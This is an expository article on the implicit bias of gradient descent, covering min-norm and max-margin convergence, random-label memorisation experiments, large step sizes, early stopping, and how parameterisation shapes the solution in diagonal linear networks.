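# How gradient descent selects simple solutions: implicit bias in neural network training

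## What is left to choose once the training data are fitted?

In machine learning, implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others when many fit the training data equally well. This tendency, which many authors call implicit regularisation, comes from the procedure itself rather than from a penalty added to the objective. It matters most for neural networks, because they usually have far more adjustable parameters than training examples, so the data alone don't determine which solution training reaches.

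### Weights, hypotheses and loss

A neural network is a formula that turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a class label. The adjustable numbers in the formula are the weights, and its layout (how many layers it has, how many units are in each, and how they are connected) is the architecture. The architecture and the values of the weights together determine the function the network computes. That function is a hypothesis about how labels depend on inputs, and it applies to unlabelled inputs as well as those in the training set.

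The parameterisation is the rule that turns weights into functions, and different weights can give the same function. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLU), which output a weighted sum of their inputs when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the function unchanged.

Training needs a loss, a number $L(\theta)$ that measures how badly the network with weights $\theta$ matches the training labels. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ collects the slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Gradient descent repeats a small step against it:

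$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the run usually starts from random weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual variant, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four components of any such system: architecture, data, task and learning rule, where the learning rule includes the starting weights and the step size. Researchers can inspect all four completely, but the outcome is hard to predict because of how they interact.

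An interpolating solution is a weight setting that fits every training example. The term also refers to the function those weights express. The question is which interpolating solution training reaches.

### Eight functions that fit the same five examples

Three bits give eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111, and there are $2^8 = 256$ functions that assign 0 or 1 to each input. Suppose the training set labels 000, 001 and 010 as 0, and 110 and 111 as 1. The inputs 011, 100 and 101 have no label, so $2^3 = 8$ of these functions fit the data perfectly.

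| Function that fits all five examples | 011 | 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first bit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| first AND second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| majority of the three bits | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| second bit if the third is 1, otherwise first bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| first AND (second OR third) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| second AND (first OR third) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| first OR (second AND third) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| first AND (second OR NOT third) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

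On each unlabelled input, four of the eight answer 0 and four answer 1, so a vote among them ends in a tie. Nothing in the five examples favours "first bit", though most people would probably pick it. The problem gets worse with more bits. With twenty bits there are 1,048,576 inputs, and a thousand labelled examples leave $2^{1{,}047{,}576}$ functions that fit.

### Striking out what the data contradict

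An older view treats learning as elimination. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, presented an algorithm that finds every rule consistent with a set of positive and negative examples, and discussed it in the context of Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The algorithm represents the set of remaining rules, called the version space, and removes any that conflict with a new example. In the three-bit case, the examples cut the 256 functions to 128, 64, 32, 16 and finally 8, and the same eight remain whatever order the examples come in.

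Elimination then stops, unless the learner started from a smaller set of rules. Suppose it considers only rules that join bits, or negated bits, with AND. Two of these fit the five examples, "first bit" and "first AND second". Both answer 0 on 011, so the learner predicts 0 there, but they give different answers on 100 and 101. The data are the same as before, so the prediction on 011 comes from the restriction to AND-rules.

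Mitchell later defined "bias" as any basis for choosing among generalisations other than consistency with the examples. Gordon and Desjardins quote this definition and distinguish representational bias, which comes from what the learner can express, from procedural bias, which comes from how it searches. Restricting the learner to AND-rules is a representational bias. Implicit bias in the modern sense is mostly procedural, though it depends heavily on how the network represents functions.

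### One moving point

At any moment, gradient descent has one weight setting, which defines one function, and the next step depends on the loss near that setting. It does not list the functions that fit the training data or test any function but the current one. For much of the run, even the current function does not fit the data.

The unlabelled inputs do not enter the loss. Training changes the network's outputs on them only because the weights that produce the outputs on labelled inputs also affect the outputs elsewhere. A table of eight weights, one per input, has no such sharing. It outputs 1 wherever the weight exceeds one half. The slope of the loss with respect to the three unlabelled entries is zero, so training never changes them. If all eight weights start at zero, training always ends at "first AND second", because the output for those three inputs stays 0. If each entry starts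 at random, with equal chances of being above or below one half, all eight functions are equally likely.

In a real network, the same weights process every input, so fitting one input also changes the outputs on others. Zhao (2026) therefore treats representation, training dynamics and statistical selection as one coupled system in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

The table also shows that "training eliminates this hypothesis" can mean three different things.

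The data may contradict a hypothesis. In the example, they contradict 248 functions, each of which gets at least one of the five labels wrong. This is true whatever method the learner uses.

A hypothesis may fit the data and still be unreachable, meaning that no run with the given starting weights and update rule ends there. For the table that starts at zero, seven of the eight fitting functions are unreachable. Which seven are unreachable depends on the starting weights.

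A hypothesis may also be reachable but improbable, meaning that some random starts or orders of the data lead to it, but most do not. Such a claim means little without a statement of what is random. It is also weaker than it sounds. If a function never appears in a hundred independent runs, its probability could still be almost 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Most experiments on neural networks can only support claims about probability, even when researchers write as if training had ruled a hypothesis out.

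### Networks that fit random labels

The three-bit example allows every possible function, but an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) makes it hard to believe that real architectures are so limited, as the AND-rules are, that few interpolating solutions remain. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they trained standard image classifiers on the true labels and again on random labels, with the same optimiser settings. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 10 classes, so guessing scores 10 per cent. ImageNet has 1,281,167 in 1,000 classes, so guessing scores 0.1 per cent. The figures below are the percentages of images classified correctly, without explicit regularisers.

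| Network and data | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones. The networks also fitted images whose pixels Zhang and colleagues had replaced with random noise. When the researchers corrupted only a fraction of the labels, test error rose steadily with that fraction while training error stayed at zero.

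A theorem in the same paper shows that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can memorise any labels for any $n$ distinct inputs of dimension $d$. The construction uses $d$ weights to project the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide. It then places $n$ thresholds, one just below each point, and gives each threshold a hidden unit that outputs zero for every point to the left of the threshold. Working from left to right, one can set each of the $n$ output weights to correct the value at its own point without changing the values at earlier points. For five examples on three bits, the construction uses 13 weights. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, it uses 102,352, about a sixteenth of the 1,649,402 weights in the small Inception network. The theorem proves only that such weights exist, while the experiments show that gradient descent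 finds weights that fit the labels.

This undercut the standard explanation of why trained models predict well. Classical theory bounds the gap between training and test error by the capacity of the set of functions $\mathcal{H}$ that the model can express. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, asks how well that set can match coin flips $\sigma_i = \pm 1$ on the training inputs:

$$R(\mathcal{H}) = \underset{\text{all flips } \sigma}{\text{average}}\;\; \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\; \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \sigma_2 h(x_2) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

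With outputs written as $\pm 1$, the set of all 256 three-bit functions scores 1, the maximum, because for every sequence of flips, some function in the set matches it. Zhang and colleagues argue that large networks also score close to 1, and a bound based on that score allows any test error.

Explicit regularisation did not fully explain why the networks generalised. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images raised the small Inception network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, so they helped but were clearly not the main cause. The regularisers mattered more on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent without them. They also did not reliably prevent memorisation. Inception V3 with dropout (randomly switching off units) and weight decay still fitted 91.18 per cent of the random ImageNet labels, although the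 small AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) reject the suggestion that gradient descent can reach only a small part of what the architecture can express, because it would then have failed to fit random labels. Their argument rules out a restriction that holds whatever the labels, but memorising solutions could still be unreachable or improbable given the true labels and a particular starting point. Such solutions almost certainly exist for the true labels. Fitting the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images together with the 10,000 test images, wrongly labelled, would give a network that is perfect on the original training data and wrong on every test image. Ordinary training does not produce such a network, and the original training labels cannot explain why, because this network fits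 them perfectly.

### An early proposal: the optimiser supplies the preference

Two years earlier, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) had found a similar puzzle by making networks larger, in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. They trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with no explicit regulariser. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as they added more units, even though the extra units could not improve the fit and, on the classical view, should have begun to hurt predictions.

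To rule out the possibility that a larger network simply contains a better approximation to the truth, they trained a very small network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and relabelled the entire dataset to agree with it. A network of that size could then match every label, so extra units could not improve the approximation. Test error still fell as the network grew, even when they randomised 5 per cent of the labels, and in that case there was no significant overfitting.

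Neyshabur and colleagues proposed that the optimiser steers training towards a solution of low complexity, perhaps measured by the norm, or overall size, of the weights. This would explain why extra units help. A larger network can copy any solution of a smaller one by setting the additional weights to zero, so the lowest norm at which it can fit the data is no higher than the smaller network's, and may be lower. They saw almost identical behaviour with batch conjugate gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at each step, so the random sampling in SGD does not seem to be the source of the bias.

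The experiments are good evidence that something other than network size limits the solution, but much weaker evidence that the optimiser does. The proposal also depends on the claim that, in a large network, the great majority of weight settings that fit the training data exactly would predict badly on new data. Neyshabur and colleagues assert this but do not measure it. If most of those settings predicted well, the architecture would explain the good predictions, and almost any method of finding a fit would work. Experiments that draw weights at random, described later, test this directly.

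They also left the measure of complexity open. Later work has used several:

- Norm: the size of the weights, for instance the square root of the sum of their squares.
- Rank: the number of linearly independent rows in a matrix of weights.
- Margin: the smallest score by which a classifier gets a training example right, after fixing the size of its weights; here larger counts as simpler.
- Polynomial degree: the largest number of input variables multiplied together in one term, when the function is written as a polynomial.
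- Sensitivity: how often the output changes when one input bit flips.
- Description length: the length of the shortest description of the function in a fixed language.

These measures of simplicity do not always agree, even for functions of three bits. The majority function, written as a polynomial, has degree 3 ($x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_1x_2x_3$), while the function that uses the third bit to choose between the other two has degree 2 ($x_1 - x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$). Yet they are equally sensitive, since for each function an average of 1.5 of the three possible bit flips change the output. Description length also depends on the language used, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, and changing the language can make a short description long or a long one short. Norm and rank depend on the weights as well as the function, so the choice of parameterisation affects them. The linear model is the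 place to begin, because there gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, provably converges to the interpolating solution of smallest norm.

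## Which solution does gradient descent reach in a linear model?

A linear model multiplies each coordinate of an input $x$ by a weight and adds the results, so its output is $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$. If there are more weights than examples, infinitely many weight settings usually fit the data. With squared error, training converges to one that depends on the starting weights. With the logistic loss, which is more common in classification, the direction of the weights converges even though the weights themselves do not.

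### Squared error: the part of the weights that never moves

Take the loss $L(w) = \tfrac12\sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2$ for training inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. A gradient step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w_t\cdot x_i)\,x_i$$

Each bracket is a number, so every step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights. We can write the weights as $w = u + v$, where $u$ is a linear combination of the training inputs and $v$ is orthogonal to all of them. The steps change only $u$, so $v$ stays at its starting value $v_0$.

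The interpolating solutions differ only in $v$. If $w$ and $w'$ both fit the data, then $(w - w')\cdot x_i = y_i - y_i = 0$ for every example. Their difference is therefore orthogonal to all the inputs, and both have the same first part, $u^*$. Training does reach $u^*$. With $X$ for the matrix whose rows are the inputs, the remaining error obeys

$$u_{t+1} - u^* = (I - \eta X^\top X)(u_t - u^*)$$

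Each step multiplies the component of the error $u_t - u^*$ along an eigenvector of $X^\top X$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. The error is a linear combination of the inputs, so it has no component along eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, and it shrinks geometrically as long as the step size $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda_{\max}$.

So training ends at $u^* + v_0$, the interpolating solution closest to the starting point. If training starts at zero, then $v_0 = 0$, and since $\|w\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2$, it reaches the interpolating solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, even though the loss has no norm term.

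Suppose a linear model has one training example, the input (1, 2) with label 5. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit it, and every gradient descent step is a multiple of (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (0.5, 1) and then (0.75, 1.5), and the error halves at each step as they approach (1, 2). Starting from (1, 0), they move along a parallel line and approach (1.8, 1.6).

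| Weights that fit | Norm | Output on the input (1, 0) | A start that leads there |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.24 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| (1.8, 1.6) | 2.41 | 1.8 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 2.5) | 2.50 | 0 | (−1, 0.5) |
| (5, 0) | 5.00 | 5 | (4, −2) |

The starting weights determine which of these solutions gradient descent reaches, and each solution can be reached from some start. Training from zero never reaches (0, 2.5), even though it is simpler than (1, 2) if simplicity is measured by the number of nonzero weights. In the three-bit table of eight weights, the starting weights determined the output for every unlabelled input because those inputs are orthogonal to the labelled ones.

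Which solution has the least norm also depends on the units of the inputs. If we record the first coordinate in millimetres instead of centimetres, the training input becomes (10, 2), and training from zero ends at weights of about (0.48, 0.10). The input that used to be (1, 0) is now (10, 0), and the model's output on it is 4.8 instead of 1.

### Logistic loss: the weights grow and the direction settles

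In classification with labels $+1$ and $-1$, the model predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. It is convenient to multiply each input by its label, giving the label-signed point $z_i = y_i x_i$. The weights classify an example correctly when its score $w \cdot z_i$ is positive, and the data are linearly separable if some $w$ makes all the scores positive. The logistic loss is $\sum_i \log(1 + e^{-w\cdot z_i})$, and its gradient step is

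$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_i \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,w_t\cdot z_i}}\; z_i$$

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that the weights grow without limit. No finite weights make the gradient zero, because every term in the sum has a positive dot product with any separating vector. But gradient descent with a small enough step does drive the gradient toward zero, which can happen only if every score, and therefore the size of the weights, goes to infinity.

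The LessWrong post *GD's implicit bias on separable data* points out that scaling up any separating vector sends the loss to zero, so growth alone does not determine the direction. Training keeps changing direction after it first separates the data because the multiplier on each example falls exponentially with its score.

Suppose the label-signed points are (3, 1), (1, 3) and (6, 6), and the weights are (10, 0). The scores are 30, 10 and 60, so the weights classify all three points correctly. The multipliers are about $e^{-30}$, $e^{-10}$ and $e^{-60}$. The multiplier for (1, 3) is nearly 500 million times the one for (3, 1), so the next step is almost exactly a small multiple of (1, 3), which turns the weights towards the second axis. If the weights were too close to the second axis, (3, 1) would dominate instead. As the weights grow, the contributions of these two points can balance only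 if their scores stay close together, so the direction of the weights approaches (1, 1). Along that direction, (6, 6) has three times the score of the other points and soon contributes almost nothing.

The direction (1, 1) is the maximum-margin separator. Scaled to length 1, it gives a smallest score of 2.83, the largest possible for these points, while (1, 0) gives only 1. In general, the points that attain the smallest score, called support vectors, come to supply nearly all of the gradient, and Soudry and colleagues proved that

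$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min \|w\|^2 \;\text{ subject to }\; w\cdot z_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i$$

For the three points, $\hat w = (\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows at most like $\log\log t$. The logarithm comes from the multipliers. When the smallest score is $m$, a step raises it by an amount proportional to $e^{-m}$, so $m$ grows like $\log t$. The loss, also about $e^{-m}$, falls like $1/t$. The distance between the normalised weights and the maximum-margin direction falls only like $1/\log t$ for almost every dataset, and the gap in margin closes at the same rate.

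Unlike in least squares, the limiting direction does not depend on the initial weights. The component of the weights orthogonal to the training inputs still never changes, but it becomes negligible as the weights keep growing. However, the initial weights still decide the label of any new input that is orthogonal to every training input, because its score never changes. The result also needs a loss with an exponential tail, since losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum-margin direction. *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) proves that SGD with a fixed step size converges to the same direction at the same $1/\log t$ rate. Some other optimisers change the direction, as a later section explains.

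Because the weights grow, the loss on unseen data can rise while the predictions improve. If the maximum-margin separator misclassifies even one validation example, the loss on that example grows like $\log t$. Soudry and colleagues saw this pattern in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, although their theorem does not cover such networks. The norm in the table is for the last layer's weights, and an epoch is one pass through the training set.

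| Epoch | Norm | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

They read the continued fall in validation error as a sign that the margin was still growing. The run is consistent with that, but nearly all of the improvement came before training error reached zero, and the last 3,600 epochs lowered validation error by only 0.2 percentage points.

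### How far from the limit does a real run stop?

At a rate of $1/\log t$, halving the error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (2026) calls the alignment "notoriously slow", and *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) gives cases in nonlinear networks where the limit is the ideal boundary but gradient descent cannot reach it in any practical time. If so, the theorem may have little bearing on the models people actually train.

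The three points above do not show the problem, because they are symmetric and training from zero moves along (1, 1) from the first step. Adding 99 further copies of (3, 1) brings it out. The copies leave every margin unchanged, so the limit is still (1, 1). But the pulls from the two sides now balance when $100\,e^{-(3w_1 + w_2)} = e^{-(w_1 + 3w_2)}$, which means $w_1 - w_2 = \tfrac12\ln 100 \approx 2.3$. That gap stays fixed while $w_1 + w_2$ grows like $\tfrac12 \log t$, so the direction creeps towards (1, 1) only as fast as the sum grows. With a step size of 0.005, approximating the logistic loss by its exponential tail gives these values:

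| Steps from zero | Angle from (1, 1) | Margin, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25° | 69% |
| 1 million | 17° | 80% |
| 1 trillion | 10° | 90% |

After a million steps, the direction is still far from its limit. The first step from zero points along the sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label, and that sum includes all 100 copies of the repeated example. The maximum-margin direction does not depend on how often an example occurs. After a finite number of steps, the direction lies between these two.

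However, training reaches a reasonably large margin much sooner than it reaches the exact maximum-margin direction. The separator (1, 0), which is 45° from the limit, has 35 per cent of the maximum margin, and training has moved past it after one step. The 2026 paper on early-stage dynamics proposes a related standard, "weak alignment", which gradient descent can meet early in training and which does not require the weights to be close to the maximum-margin direction. For prediction, this may be more useful than a claim about the exact direction, since bounds on test error that use the margin do not need it to be the largest possible.

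### Larger steps

Another reply is that the slow rate applies only to small steps. Classical theory assumes a step size small enough that the loss falls at every step. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, this means a step size below 8. Wu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that gradient descent still approaches the maximum-margin limit with any constant step size if the support vectors span the data.

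Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, then studied how large steps affect the speed of gradient descent. One of their datasets has just two distinct label-signed points, (1, 0.2) and (−2, 0.2), and they ran it with step sizes up to 32. With a step size of 32, the weights go from zero to (−8, 3.2), then to about (8, 6.4), then to about (−24, 9.6). Each of these steps leaves one point correctly classified and the other misclassified, so the first coordinate swings back and forth and the loss fluctuates. The second coordinate, which lies along the maximum-margin direction (0, 1), rises at every step.

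They proved that the oscillation ends within a number of steps proportional to $\eta$, after which the loss falls steadily at a rate of about $1/(\eta t)$. Training for $T$ steps with $\eta$ proportional to $T$ can therefore reach a loss of about $1/T^2$. On a two-point dataset they constructed, a constant step size for which the loss never rises cannot achieve a loss better than order $1/T$.

Two 2026 papers prove tighter bounds on the length of the oscillating phase. Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, showed that in two dimensions its length has an upper bound that does not depend on the step size. The region of low loss widens along the maximum-margin direction, so a step that jumps over it must be long, and each jump multiplies the progress along that direction by at least $1 + \gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the largest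 margin of the data. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, extended the improvement to any number of dimensions. With $\eta = 1/\epsilon$, gradient descent reaches loss $\epsilon$ within a constant times $(\ln 1/\epsilon)^p$ steps, where $p$ depends on the margin and on the rank of the data. For data of high rank with a margin of 0.1, $p$ exceeds 200 in their formula, so this bound is tighter than the older one only at losses far too small to matter in practice. They prove no lower bound, so the actual number of steps may be much smaller.

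These results concern the loss, and a fast fall in the loss does not guarantee a large margin. Ignoring the number of examples, a loss of $\epsilon$ means that every score is at least about $\log(1/\epsilon)$, but the margin is the smallest score divided by the norm of the weights. The 2024 bound allows a norm of order $\eta$. If $\eta$ grows in proportion to $T$, the margin guaranteed by the bound shrinks towards zero, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove a good margin in this case. Large constant steps therefore speed up training, but they have not yet been shown to speed up alignment.

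Alignment improves faster when the step size grows as the gradient shrinks. Nacson et al. (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, used such steps to improve the rate from $1/\log t$ to $\log t/\sqrt t$ for the exponential loss. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) lists still faster rates for the margin gap, $1/t$ for normalised gradient descent and $\log t/t^2$ for accelerated methods. In the dataset with 100 copies, dividing each gradient by the current loss lets $w_1 + w_2$ grow by a roughly constant amount per step while the gap stays at 2.3, so the error in direction falls like $1/t$.

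Such schedules also make the loss fall faster. *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradient descent with steps that adapt to the current loss reaches an arbitrarily small loss after at most $1/\gamma^2$ steps. On the hardest datasets, no method that uses gradients of the full training loss can even find a separator in fewer steps, up to a constant factor. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that a simple increasing schedule, fixed in advance, gives exponentially fast convergence without an oscillating phase. The slowness is therefore due to the constant step, and a run with a different schedule may end much nearer the limit.

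### When stopping early is better

When labels are noisy, stopping a run early can improve the solution, contrary to the objection's premise that it makes the solution worse. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies Gaussian inputs with random labels whose probabilities follow a true logistic model. With at least as many dimensions as examples, the training data are separable even though the underlying distribution is not, so the maximum-margin separator fits the noise as well as the signal.

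If training stops at a suitable time, the expected logistic loss on new data approaches the best possible value as the sample grows, and the model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones. Loss on new data goes to infinity if training continues indefinitely. The misclassification rate need not worsen as severely, but for a broad class of these problems, early stopping needs only polynomially many examples to make the excess error small, while every method that interpolates, or fits all the training labels, needs exponentially many. The good solution in these problems gets some training labels wrong, so no rule for choosing among interpolating solutions can select it.

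The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the result shows what a well-tuned run could achieve. The same paper compares early stopping with an explicit penalty on the squared norm. For a wide class of convex problems, each point on the gradient descent path has a corresponding penalised solution whose norm differs by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and whose direction differs by at most 45°. This match is loose, since 45° is the full angle between (1, 1) and (1, 0) in the three-point example.

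### Data that no line separates

If some examples conflict, part of the weight vector has a finite optimum. Suppose the input (1, 0) appears three times, twice with label $+1$ and once with label $-1$, and the input (0, 1) appears once with label $+1$. Because of the conflicting examples, $w_1$ converges to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, where the model gives label $+1$ a probability of two thirds. No example conflicts with the last one, so $w_2$ grows like $\log t$.

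Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, proved that every dataset has a unique largest part that is separable in the required sense, and that gradient descent from zero follows a ray whose direction is the maximum-margin separator of that part. The ray is generally offset from the origin, by the finite optimum for the remaining examples. The error in the direction shrinks like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, and the error in the offset shrinks much faster, like $(\ln t)^2/\sqrt t$.

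*Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024) notes that the loss has a single finite minimiser if no part of the data is separable and the inputs span the whole space. With small steps, the solution therefore doesn't depend on the training procedure. Large steps are less safe here than on separable data, because gradient descent can cycle without ever reaching the minimiser.

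## How does the way a model is parameterised change the solution reached?

For a linear model with the single training example (1, 2) and label 5, gradient descent from zero ends at the weights (1, 2). If we parameterise the same linear functions differently, gradient descent can reach a different solution. The available functions and their losses stay the same, but a step in the weights moves the function by a different amount.

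### A linear model built from squares

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) replaces each weight of a linear model with a difference of two squares, $w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$. The result is a diagonal linear network, a two-layer network without ReLUs in which each hidden unit receives only one input coordinate. Training adjusts $u$ and $v$. Their entries all start at $\alpha$, so the squares cancel and $w$ starts at zero whatever $\alpha$ is.

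Let $g_i$ be the slope of the loss with respect to $w_i$. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, the chain rule gives

$$\dot u_i = -2u_i g_i, \qquad \dot v_i = 2v_i g_i, \qquad \dot w_i = -4(u_i^2 + v_i^2)\,g_i$$

The product $u_iv_i$ stays at $\alpha^2$, because one factor grows at the same relative rate as the other shrinks. Since $(u_i^2+v_i^2)^2 = (u_i^2 - v_i^2)^2 + 4u_i^2v_i^2$, we can remove $u$ and $v$ from the equation for $w$:

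$$\dot w_i = -4\sqrt{w_i^2 + 4\alpha^4}\;\,g_i$$

Ordinary gradient flow on $w$ would have a constant in place of the square root. When $\alpha$ is large, the square root is nearly constant, so $w$ follows almost the same path as under ordinary gradient flow. When $\alpha$ is tiny, each weight changes at a rate roughly proportional to its current size, so a weight that becomes larger than the others also grows faster.

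For the example (1, 2), the second slope is always twice the first. Solving the equation gives $w_1 = 2\alpha^2\sinh s$ and $w_2 = 2\alpha^2 \sinh 2s$, where $s$ rises from zero until $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. The function $\sinh$ is almost linear near zero and grows exponentially further out. When $\alpha$ is large, the sum reaches 5 while $s$ is still small, so $w_2$ ends at about twice $w_1$. A small $\alpha$ requires a large $s$, which makes $w_2$ many times larger than $w_1$.

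| Starting scale $\alpha$ | Final $w$ | L1 norm | L2 norm | Output on the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 3.00 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 2.96 | 2.24 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 2.58 | 2.43 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 2.51 | 2.49 | 0.02 |

Of all the solutions that fit, (1, 2) has the smallest Euclidean (L2) norm, while (0, 2.5) has the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Unlike the ordinary linear model, the diagonal network gets as close to (0, 2.5) as we like if $\alpha$ is small enough.

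Woodworth and colleagues proved the general result. For any number of examples, if gradient flow fits the data, it ends at the interpolating solution that minimises

$$Q_\alpha(w) = \alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac z2$$

The slope of $Q_\alpha$ in coordinate $i$ is $\operatorname{arcsinh}(w_i/2\alpha^2)$. In the example, this slope is $s$ for the first coordinate and $2s$ for the second, so the slopes form a multiple of the training input. With several training examples, they form a linear combination of the inputs, which is the condition for minimising $Q_\alpha$ among the solutions that fit the data. For small $z$, $q(z)$ is close to $z^2/4$, which gives the L2 norm. For large $z$, it grows like $|z|\log|z|$, which gives the L1 norm in the limit.

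Training the ordinary linear model ends at the weights closest to the start among those that fit the data. Woodworth and colleagues show that applying the same rule to $u$ and $v$ gives the correct solution in the two limits but not between them.

The L1 limit can also be very hard to reach. In the example, an $\alpha$ of about 0.006 brings $w_1$ down to 0.01. If the training input is (1.8, 2) instead, the same $\alpha$ leaves $w_1$ at about 0.65, and reaching 0.01 takes an $\alpha$ of about $1.6\times10^{-12}$. In general, a polynomially large $\alpha$ is enough to approximate the least-L2 solution, but some problems need an exponentially small $\alpha$ to approximate the least-L1 solution. Starting that close to zero also slows training, because zero is a saddle point. Deeper networks, with $w_i = u_i^D - v_i^D$ and $D \ge 3$, have the same two limits, but a polynomially small $\alpha$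 is enough to approximate the least-L1 solution.

### Lazy and rich training

Near its starting weights $\theta_0$, any smooth network is approximately linear in its weights:

$$f(\theta, x) \approx f(\theta_0, x) + (\theta - \theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0, x)$$

If this approximation stays accurate until the end of training, the network behaves like a linear model whose inputs are the fixed features $\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0, x)$. This is the lazy regime, or kernel regime. In the rich regime, the features change during training. The neural tangent kernel is the dot product of the features of two inputs:

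$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(\theta, x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(\theta, x')$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on $x'$ changes the output on $x$. In the lazy regime, this kernel hardly changes during training, and a model that starts with zero output ends at the fit with the smallest norm, as defined by the kernel.

For the diagonal network, the kernel is $4\sum_i (u_i^2+v_i^2)\,x_i x_i'$. With $\alpha = 10$, the coefficient of the second coordinate rises from 800 to 800.04 during training. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it rises from 0.0008 to about 10, while the first coordinate's coefficient rises only to about 0.06. In this case, fitting the data makes the second coordinate dominate the kernel by the end of training.

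A lazy network cannot adapt to the data in this way. If its output starts at zero, its final predictions are linear in the training labels: the solution for the sum of two label sets is the sum of their two solutions. Take the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The least-L1 solutions are:

| Labels | Least-L1 weights |
|---|---|
| 1, 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | (0, 0, 1) |

If a lazy network reached the first two solutions, it would have to end at (1, 1, 0) for the third set of labels. So no fixed kernel gives all three solutions, whereas a diagonal network gets arbitrarily close to each if its starting scale is small enough. An uneven start can bias a lazy network towards some coordinates, but that bias is fixed before training uses any data.

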